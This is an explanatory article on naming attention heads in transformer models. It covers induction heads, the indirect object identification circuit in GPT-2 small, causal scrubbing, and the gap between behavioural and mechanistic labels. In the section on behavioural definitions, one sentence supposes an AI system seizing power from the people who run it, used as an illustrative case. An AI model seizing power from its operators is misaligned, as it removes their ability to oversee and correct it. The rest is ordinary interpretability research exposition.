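# Naming attention heads and other model components: behaviour, mechanism and the limits of a label

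## What attention heads are and how they get their names

Transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To do this well, a model has to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and attention heads are the components that do this. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Each head's job emerges from training, which sets the numbers inside the head, and nobody assigns it in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, work out the job afterwards. When they think they know what a head does, they usually give it a name.

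"Induction head" is probably the best known of these names. Head 5.5 of GPT-2 small (layer 5, head 5, both counted from zero), for example, carries this label in the literature. A reader might take the label to mean that after a sequence like [A][B] ... [A], the head attends to [B] and makes the model more likely to output [B] again. The reader might also infer that the head does this by one particular mechanism, that it behaves this way on newspaper prose as well as on test strings, that the model would predict worse without it, or that repeating patterns is all it ever does. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and knowing what a head computes helps to identify that evidence.

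### Inside a head

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer reads it, computes a result, and adds that result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself but carries what each layer adds to the layers after it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which give the probabilities for the next token. Most transformers also have an MLP in each layer, a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately.

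An attention head works across positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. From it the head forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the matrices come from training. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much $i$ attends to $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

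The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. In a model like GPT-2, $j$ runs only over the current position and earlier ones. The head then adds this to the residual stream at $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

This is the standard form. Newer models use variants of it, such as the grouped-query attention in Llama 3 (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

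The four matrices work only in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear together in the attention score, which is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ before scaling, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear together in the output. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair, traced back to the input tokens, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. They call the second pair, traced from the tokens through to the logits, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. Researchers can study the two circuits separately by running a model once to record its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

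The split between the QK and OV circuits limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The QK circuit pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV circuit maps "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit processes all three words together. Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and report seeing them often.

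Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. This addition is a large part of why a single head looks like something one could name.

### The induction circuit

A head in the first layer receives only the token embeddings and information about position. It can find earlier copies of the current token, but the vector at an earlier position contains no information about neighbouring tokens, so the head cannot pick out the token that came after a copy. Two heads in different layers can do this together. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small two-layer attention-only transformers but never in one-layer models.

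*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". After reading the second "cat", the model has to predict what comes next.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token one step back and writes a version of that token into the residual stream at the current position. At "sat" it attends to "cat", so the vector at "sat" now carries the information that the token is "sat" and that the token before it was "cat".

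The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "cat", it forms a query from the current token. Its keys draw on the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" effectively means "comes after cat". This key matches the query, so the head attends to "sat". The OV circuit then copies the information from that position and raises the logit of "sat". Once "sat" has been added, the same steps raise the logit of "on", then "the", so the circuit can repeat whole passages. If the current token has not appeared before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token of the text and do nothing.

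The later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output, and the name for this is K-composition. In symbols, with $e$ for a token's embedding and everything irrelevant left out, the residual stream at "sat" is roughly $e_{\text{sat}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{\text{cat}}$. The attention score from the second "cat" therefore contains the term

$$e_{\text{cat}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{cat}}$$

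which is large if the product of the two matrices in the middle tends to match tokens with themselves. An induction head built this way should have a matching matrix here and a copying matrix in its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues checked both by looking at eigenvalues (positive ones mean, roughly, that groups of tokens promote themselves), and the induction heads in their model came out near the extreme on both counts. A later head can also read an earlier one through its queries or its values, which gives Q-composition and V-composition. Q-composition, like K-composition, changes where the later head attends. V-composition changes what it moves.

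The minimal induction circuit has one previous-token head feeding one induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on a small task of matching images to labels. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer and several strong induction heads in the second, with many-to-many connections between the two groups.

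The name "induction head" comes from inductive reasoning. If B followed A earlier in the context, B is more likely to follow A again, and Olsson and colleagues describe the heads as crystallising that inference. Researchers have sometimes defined the term by the heads' behaviour and sometimes by their mechanism.

### Three ways to examine a head

Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring what changes. The crude version sets the output to zero. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts, because later parts of the model may rely on that average as a constant.

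Activation patching runs the model on one input but swaps in a component's activation from another input. If the two inputs differ only in the names they mention, any change in the prediction comes from information about the names in that component's activation. Path patching, a refinement, makes the swap only along chosen routes, such as from one head straight to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

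Direct logit attribution relies on the residual stream being a sum. Multiplying one head's output by the unembedding matrix gives that head's direct contribution to each token's logit, up to a rescaling step (layer normalisation) just before the end. A head that affects the output only through later heads scores low on this measure. The method also involves no intervention, and Barez and colleagues class a closely related method, the logit lens, as correlational. The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model.

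### Where the names come from

The oldest names for attention heads come from their attention patterns. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that in 2019 researchers found heads in BERT, an earlier transformer, that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the nouns they stood for. It also describes later work showing that attention patterns could be altered drastically without changing the model's predictions, and that removing the tokens with the most attention often made little difference. These results pushed the field towards interventions like ablation, but names based on patterns are still used. The plainest is "previous-token head", which describes a head that, from position $i$, puts most of its attention on position $i-1$.

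Other heads are named for their inputs and outputs. Successor heads, for example, take "Monday" and promote "Tuesday", or take "1" and promote "2" (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023, *Successor Heads*).

A head can also be named for its role in a particular task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence.

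### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated the sentences from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

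The researchers were looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that accounts for the behaviour. They started at the logits and worked backwards. Using path patching, they replaced each head's activation with its activation on a matching sentence about three unrelated people, then measured how much the gap between the two names' logits fell.

Three heads in the late layers had a large positive effect on the output. They attended mostly to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Tests on the heads' OV circuits supported this guess, and Wang and colleagues called them "name mover heads". Given a name, the three heads put it among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

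Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to find what steers the name movers to "Mary" and away from "John". By patching, they found four heads that act on the name movers' queries. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named them "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject. The four heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal mattered more, since reversing it moved the gap between the names by more than twice as much as reversing the name signal.

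Tracing back another step revealed the heads that detect the repetition of "John". The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and signal the repetition |
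| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail at the task when they knocked out all three name movers, but the gap between its scores for the two names shrank by only 5% because other heads, called backup heads, compensated. The eight backup heads vary in behaviour. Four closely resemble name movers, while one tends to copy the subject.

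Head 5.5 is also in the table. On random tokens shown twice, it has one of the five highest induction scores in the model, so evidence from outside the task supports the label. In an IOI sentence, however, the token after the first "John" is "went", which is not a useful answer. The rest of the circuit uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the earlier position of "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the function originally described, and say that they did not investigate how it works.

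The evidence is uneven across the classes. The name movers' weights were checked, but those of the duplicate-token and induction heads were not, for lack of time. The paper calls heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are blurrier than those of other heads in their classes. The circuit running alone recovers 87% of the full model's gap between the names. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete.

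The names are still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case, partly because it can compare its results with existing literature on the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The answer differs slightly from the original account. It says the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues described them as redirecting the name movers' attention. It also lists the canonical induction heads as 5.8 and 6.9, replacing 5.5 with 5.8, one of the fuzzy heads.

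## Deciding whether the name refers to behaviour or mechanism

Wang and colleagues call head 5.5 of GPT-2 small an induction head because of what it does on a string of random tokens shown twice. They did not check its weights, so the label does not specify the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the term a year earlier, had examined the weights and used it for heads that copy through a particular circuit. A reader who sees "induction head" in a paper about a large model can easily assume the head uses that circuit, even if nobody has looked for it in the large model.

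### The two definitions

A mechanistic definition classifies a head by how it produces its output. For Elhage and colleagues, this meant copying by composition with a previous-token head. They picked out these heads for their strong composition and then examined the composed matrix. This check was not circular, because strong composition only means that the later head reads what the earlier one writes. The heads would have failed the check if the composed matrix had not matched tokens with themselves.

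Olsson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", concede that the earlier paper was "a bit vague" about the definition of an induction head. It had given one name to several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. To study larger models, Olsson and colleagues needed a definition they could measure, and MLP layers make weights much harder to analyse. So they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

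Random tokens have no grammar or stock phrases, so induction is one of the few useful ways to predict the next token. A head that finds the right token in a random sequence cannot be relying on which words usually go together.

Under this definition, whether the heads also have the circuit is an empirical question. Olsson and colleagues checked this in small attention-only models, where the behavioural scores correlated well with measures computed from the weights. They could not do this in models with MLP layers, whose heads they were unable to reverse engineer. A head in their largest model, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, therefore counts as an induction head based on its behavioural scores alone.

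Any head in the two-head circuit should show the behaviour, but other heads may show it too. Many writers explain induction heads with a diagram of the previous-token head feeding the induction head, then say that induction heads may account for much of what large models learn from context. The diagram comes from a two-layer model, while the claim about large models concerns heads selected by score. A reader who puts the two together will wrongly conclude that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models. Some researchers avoid the problem by saying "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour.

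### Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

The circuit with one previous-token head is the simplest way to build an induction head, but there are others, such as a circuit that matches a longer prefix. If the text contains [X][A][B] and later [X][A], an induction head that also receives information from two tokens back can match both X and A. This helps when A has appeared several times, followed by different tokens.

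Elhage and colleagues' model was less simple than they first reported. A software bug affected their diagram of how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. To save time, the code had reordered a product of matrices, which does not change some quantities, such as the trace, but does change the matrix norm they wanted. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

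Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a quite different mechanism, based on token positions, in GPT-2, which adds positional information to the residual stream. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", if we count each word and the full stop as one token for simplicity, the first "cat" is token 2. At the second "cat", an earlier head attends to the first "cat" and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts this position forward by one, so the head attends to token 3, "sat". This is Q-composition, whereas the circuit from the two-layer model uses K-composition. The method is called pointer arithmetic, after the way programs calculate memory addresses. Models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, including those with the popular rotary scheme, cannot use it.

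On repeated random tokens, both mechanisms make the head attend to "sat" or its equivalent, so a good score does not show which one the head uses. Ablating every previous-token head could distinguish them. The circuit that works through keys should fail, while pointer arithmetic should survive because it relies instead on a head that finds earlier copies of the current token. The name "induction head" does not specify which mechanism the model uses, so predicting the result from the name would be a guess.

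### How much the two-head account explains

The original account of induction heads leaves a lot out, even in a two-layer attention-only model, where it should do best. The researchers who developed the causal scrubbing method tested the account on such a model, with eight heads in each layer. They identified two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, and a previous-token head in the first, 0.0.

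Causal scrubbing tests a claim about which parts of a computation matter. If the two-head account is complete, three things follow:

- An induction head's query depends only on the embedding of the current token.
- Its key depends only on what the previous-token head wrote, and that head passes on only the token one step back.
- Its value depends only on the embedding of the token it attends to.

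If the account is right, nothing else that reaches the head should make a difference. So the researchers replaced everything else with the corresponding activations from an unrelated text, which should leave the model predicting as well as before.

They measured prediction by the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better. The test used ordinary web text, but only at tokens where induction tends to help more than knowing which token usually follows the current one. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers fed the induction heads an unrelated text for all their inputs, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the heads contribute on these tokens, and the researchers scored each account by how much of the gap it restored:

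$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The two-head account recovered 35%, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it several times. The table gives the loss recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to the query, key or value alone, and to all three together.

| What the account allows the induction heads to use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
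|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Scrubs these again, but treats the three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
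| Also separates typical from atypical attention in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The value part of the original account held up well, and the query part held up worst. One reason is that first-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation before the induction heads read it. The induction heads can adapt to this change during training, so they need more than the raw embedding.

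Longer prefixes also mattered. For example, the model reads "Dursley" as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so at a later "Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence. Allowing the heads to use the last three tokens raised the recovered loss from 62% to 76%.

The researchers treated heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 separately. These heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever they are. When the current token was "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attended to every "Democratic" in the passage. First-layer heads receive only embeddings, so attending to another copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. Borrowing an attention pattern from an unrelated text stopped the heads from attending to copies, because the copies in that text were in different places. But head 0.2 also attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", so it doesn't respond only to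 copies of the same token.

The previous-token head didn't always attend to the previous token either. In "I've", where the tokeniser splits the apostrophe into two tokens, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". It also behaved unusually after "a" and "an". On full stops, it often attended more to the full stop itself. The last account in the table includes a short list of such exceptions.

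The measure behind the 35% can exceed 100% if scrubbing happens to improve the predictions, and it can fall below zero. It is therefore not a true fraction, and the 35% doesn't show that the two-head mechanism produces about a third of the effect. A wrong account can also score well when scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, so that the average barely changes. Vague accounts have an advantage too, because an account on which every input matters leaves nothing to scrub and so recovers 100% without explaining anything. This is why the researchers preferred the last account, at 89%, to the one that recovered 91% by leaving four heads unscrubbed.

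When asked to guess the result for the two-head account, some of the researchers who worked on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* came fairly close, so they evidently hadn't thought the minimal circuit was a full explanation. It may still be the best short description, since its paths are probably the ones to keep if only one path each into the query, key and value is allowed. The experiment leaves open whether the account is mostly right with details missing or covers only a small part of what the heads do. There is much less reason to assume that the simple circuit explains a head deep inside a model with billions of parameters.

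### What each kind of definition is good for

A behavioural definition is attractive because people can check it by running the head on suitable inputs and looking at the result. Establishing a mechanism is much harder, as work on models with two layers shows. The behavioural check requires no theory of how the head works, and the classification still holds if a later theory turns out to be wrong.

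Fire shows why it matters whether a name refers to behaviour or mechanism. People could always identify fire as something hot and bright that spreads to dry wood and cooks food. In the eighteenth century, many chemists defined it by a mechanism, the escape of a substance called phlogiston from the burning material. They were wrong about the mechanism, but people could still identify fires by their heat and light. The mechanistic definition also did some harm, because it gave people the impression that they understood burning. Using "induction head" in its mechanistic sense for a head in a large model, without tracing the circuit, risks giving a similar false impression.

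A behavioural definition is also the right one when people care about the behaviour itself. For example, a definition of seizing power that required a particular internal cause could exclude cases where an AI system seizes power from the people who run it through a different cause, even though those cases matter just as much.

A name that refers to a mechanism, if correct, tells people much more than one that refers to behaviour. If people know that an induction head finds its target through a previous-token head, they can predict what will happen when they ablate the previous-token head, or when the text contains two competing matches. A behavioural label supports far fewer predictions, because the head may be using any of several other rules that happen to agree with induction on the test inputs. Shared mechanism is also better evidence that a class is a real category, since unlike things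 can easily share a surface property. For example, classifying animals by whether they swim and have fins would group whales with fish.

In GPT-2 small, grouping heads by their scores alone puts heads with different functions in the same class. Two of the induction heads in the IOI circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, and two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying, so all four are induction heads by the behavioural definition. In an IOI sentence, though, 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" to the output, while 5.5 and 6.9 help to steer the name movers away from "John".

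Olsson and colleagues found similar variety in their 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met their definition could also match patterns in a made-up classification task. Each line gave a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number for that combination of types, as in "June grape: 1". At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different combination.

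Olsson and colleagues suggest two explanations for why heads that match abstract patterns also copy random tokens. Such a head may run a general algorithm for finding similar cases, of which exact copying is the simplest instance. Or it may copy literally when it reads the embeddings directly, and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers. The scores on random tokens are compatible with both explanations, and the researchers could not reverse engineer the head to find out which is correct.

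### Extensional and intensional definitions

Computer scientists similarly call two programs extensionally equal if they give the same output for every input, though the programs can still differ intensionally, in the steps they take. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until a list is in order, while merge sort divides the list, sorts the parts and combines them. Both return the same sorted list, but they take very different amounts of time on long lists, and a fault halfway through would damage their results differently.

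The behavioural definition of an induction head resembles extensional equality, but it is weaker. Extensional equality requires the same output on every input, whereas heads are scored only on repeated random tokens, which are a tiny and unusual part of what a language model can receive. Two heads with identical scores may do different things on a newspaper article. So a reader can't infer from the label how a head works or how it behaves on most inputs.

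Causal scrubbing can also run into the limits of extensional evidence, even though it intervenes inside the model. Suppose one account treats part of a computation as a single step, and another divides it into three steps that together give the same result. If the three-step account adds no claim that an intervention could test, both accounts will recover the same loss, and the test cannot show which one describes the steps the model takes.

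Mathematicians also define things in both ways. They usually define a vector space by axioms, which are rules for how its elements behave under addition and scaling, and anything that satisfies the axioms is a vector space. They can also construct a particular space from real numbers. But they may define the real numbers themselves by axioms, so one definition can contain both kinds.

An attention head's prefix-matching score measures attention, which is internal to the model, so it looks like evidence about mechanism to someone studying the model's text output. But the same score is evidence about behaviour if the question is how the head arrives at its attention pattern.

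### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Philosophers of science have worked on this problem mostly with biology and neuroscience in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies their work to neural networks. It draws on an account in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation must identify these parts and show what each contributes causally, whereas a list of regularities, however reliable, only describes the phenomenon. A good mechanistic explanation also shows how to change the phenomenon.

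By this standard, a high prefix-matching score describes a head without explaining it. The circuit in the two-layer model is an explanation because it has parts (two heads), activities (moving information about the previous token, matching, copying) and an order for those activities. The causal scrubbing results show that this explanation is missing some parts.

Williams and colleagues also argue that the contrast between behaviour and mechanism can mislead. Behaviour helps researchers identify plausible mechanisms, especially in unusual cases and when a system fails. For example, long division and a memorised table give the same answers to easy problems but fail on different hard ones. Researchers also need to know how a part affects the whole system before they can say what the part is for.

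They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and mechanisms exist at more than one of these levels. A neuron's firing is a basic step in one explanation and what needs explaining in another. Similarly, "the head attends to the token after the previous match" can be a step in an explanation of indirect object identification (IOI) and still need explaining itself. Which level to choose depends on what the researcher wants to do.

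Under the stricter test in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), an explanation is mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, makes predictions that could turn out false, and traces a continuous causal chain from cause to effect. A behavioural label for an induction head can meet the first three conditions, because it makes a testable prediction about a real component of the network, but it doesn't provide the causal chain.

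An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that contradicted each other, though both looked valid. To choose between rival accounts, they recommend several virtues, one of which is being hard to vary. They define it with the function

$$hv(E) = \log \operatorname{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

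where $\operatorname{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if explanation $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this quantity, either because it fits the data less well or because it adds more complexity than the better fit is worth.

The two-head account of induction looks easy to vary in this sense. Adding the other first-layer heads takes few words, and it raised the recovered loss from 35% to 62%. The list of exceptions for quotation marks, articles and full stops looks more like a patch, since it takes some detail to state and added only three percentage points. The comparison is rough, because recovered loss is not the accuracy in the formula and the accounts have no measure of complexity. But it gives some reason to treat the original circuit as a first approximation.

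### Names that claim more than the evidence

A name can also suggest an ability that neither the behaviour nor the mechanism supports. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a note of the same title, says that the essay ridicules three mistakes caused by sloppy thinking, and that McDermott admitted to making them himself.

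McDermott criticised the habit of giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and is likely to mislead himself most of all. He proposed calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it does part of the work of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes it in an essay on fallacies about AI.

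Attention heads already have names of this kind, such as "Head 5.5", which identifies where the component is but not what it does. McDermott's test is to write out the evidence for a label using only the head's number, then ask whether a reader would arrive at the label unaided. "Previous-token head" would usually pass, at least for the texts someone has checked. "Induction head" passes in its behavioural sense if the reader knows about the random tokens. Names taken from human psychology are less likely to pass.

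In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call cognitive heads in six open Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They named groups of heads after eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. To find these heads, they had GPT-4o break reasoning questions into subquestions and label each with the function it required. Human annotators checked and corrected the results, which left 3,402 subquestions.

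While a model answered a subquestion, researchers recorded each head's output at the five answer tokens that another language model had chosen as most important. They then trained a classifier to predict the function label from these outputs. The heads that contributed most to predicting "logical reasoning" were named logical reasoning heads, and likewise for the other seven functions.

This procedure finds heads whose outputs help distinguish kinds of question. A head could do that without carrying out the function in its name. For instance, arithmetic questions contain more numbers, so a head that only responded to numbers might help the classifier recognise "mathematical calculation". The classifier received each head's output together with the average output of the head's layer, so it did not test heads in isolation.

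Ma and colleagues therefore ablated the heads, shrinking their outputs almost to zero, and compared the effect with ablating the same number of random heads. They measured accuracy as the share of answers that stayed similar to the model's original answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on retrieval questions was 85% after they ablated random heads and 8% after they ablated the retrieval heads. For most functions and models, ablating the named heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones, often by a wide margin.

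The results are less clear on whether each group serves its own function. When Ma and colleagues ablated the retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, only 33% of answers to knowledge-recall questions stayed similar, compared with 38% when they ablated the knowledge-recall heads. On COMET, another measure of similarity, ablating the knowledge-recall heads had the larger effect, however. The two groups were more distinct in Qwen3 8B, where ablating the retrieval heads damaged recall answers no more than ablating random heads did, as measured by accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating the "mathematical calculation" heads left 80% of mathematical answers similar, while ablating random heads left 70%, the opposite of what the name suggests.

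There is good evidence that many of these heads matter for answering the questions, but the names also imply that the model has a separable faculty of retrieval or inference and that these heads implement it. The size of the groups is also a problem, because the 139 heads in Llama 3.1 8B's "inference" group may do many different things. A label like "heads whose outputs help to identify inference questions" is clumsy, but it is limited to what the classifier results show.

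### Choosing a definition for the purpose

A behavioural definition is usually better for finding candidates. Someone who wants to know which of a thousand heads might copy from context can score them all on repeated random tokens, without a theory about their weights. The resulting list of heads to investigate may include name movers, and it may miss heads that use context in ways that random tokens do not reveal. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

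To predict the effect of an intervention, a researcher needs to know the mechanism, or at least the part that the intervention will disturb. For example, before ablating a previous-token head to stop a model from copying, a researcher needs evidence that the model's copying heads depend on it. The copying heads' scores on random tokens do not provide that evidence. If the mechanism is only partly known, as in the two-layer model above, the prediction should be cautious, particularly about texts unlike those in the test.

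"Both models have induction heads" can mean that both have heads that continue repeated sequences, or that both use the same algorithm to do so. Running the same behavioural test on both models is enough to support the first claim, even if their architectures differ. Matching scores are weak evidence for the second. GPT-2 can find the next token by pointer arithmetic and a model with rotary attention cannot, yet heads in both could score well on repeated random tokens. A paper that counts induction heads across a family of models should state that it counts them by score, and keep "induction circuit" for the models in which someone has traced the connections.

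## Scoring a head's behaviour and finding what the score mistakes

Two researchers who use scores to count the induction heads in the same model can get different totals, because the result depends on the formula, the test sequence and the cut-off. Researchers often start with the two scores Olsson and colleagues devised, one for each half of their behavioural definition.

### The two formulas

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. In its simplest form, a researcher shows the model a block of $N$ random tokens twice. For each position $i$ in the second copy, the researcher records the attention weight $A_{ij}$ on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. That token is always $N-1$ positions back, so the score is

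$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-N+1}$$

Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary. They showed each block four times and averaged over ten examples. A token in the last copy therefore has three correct targets, but its attention weights can only sum to one. Averaging the weights on correct targets separately gives even a perfect head a score of 0.5, while adding them up for each token before averaging gives it a score of 1. This makes scores from different versions of the test hard to compare.

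The copying score measures what the head writes. Let $\ell_t$ be the amount that the head's output adds directly to the logit of token $t$, let $\bar\ell$ be the mean of these amounts, and let $a$ be the token the head attends to. Then

$$r_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t - \bar\ell), \qquad \text{copying ratio} = \frac{r_a}{\sum_t r_t}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the sample. Subtracting the mean makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and a head attending to B adds 3 to the logit of A, 5 to B, −1 to C and 1 to D. The mean is 2, so only A and B count as raised, by 1 and 3, and the ratio is 0.75. Olsson and colleagues rescale the result to run from −1, for a head that only raises other tokens, to 1, for a head that only raises the attended one.

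Like direct logit attribution, the copying score misses whatever a head does through later heads.

### A worked example

This example uses the sequence A B C D A B C D, with positions numbered 1 to 8, and an invented head with the attention weights below.

| Position | Token | Earlier occurrence | Correct target | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 1 | 2 (B) | 0.70 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 3 (C) | 0.55 |
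| 7 | C | 3 | 4 (D) | 0.05 |
| 8 | D | 4 | 5 (A) | 0.30 |

The last target is in the second copy because the token after the first D is the second A. The four weights average 0.40, so the head meets the prefix-matching half of the definition if the cut-off is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. The average also doesn't show how uneven the weights are. A head with a weight of 0.40 at every position would get the same score, although this head puts almost no weight on its target at C.

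Heads rarely fall into two distinct groups by score. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. The separation was sharper in their small models than in the full-size ones, so a cut-off in a large model is more likely to separate heads with similar scores. This is one reason to report the score itself as a graded label.

It is also easy to score the wrong position. Since a correction in September 2022, the paper has described the target as an earlier token that was followed by the current one, which for the second B would be A. But according to the same definition, the head attends to the token induction would predict next, which is C, and this is the position to score. Attention from the second B to the first B is the pattern of a duplicate-token head.

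### What random tokens leave out

Because random tokens contain no stock phrases, a high score is good evidence that a head relies on the repetition. But the head might use syntax or topic on ordinary text and continue a repetition only as a fallback, when the text has no other structure to use. Some heads may also score low because random tokens are too unlike the training text for them to respond. Researchers can look for such heads by replacing the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document and measuring how much worse the model predicts. They used this test to find the low-scoring heads in GPT-2 small that depend on distant context, though it is unclear what those heads do. The score also misses fuzzy induction, in which a head matches similar tokens instead of identical ones.

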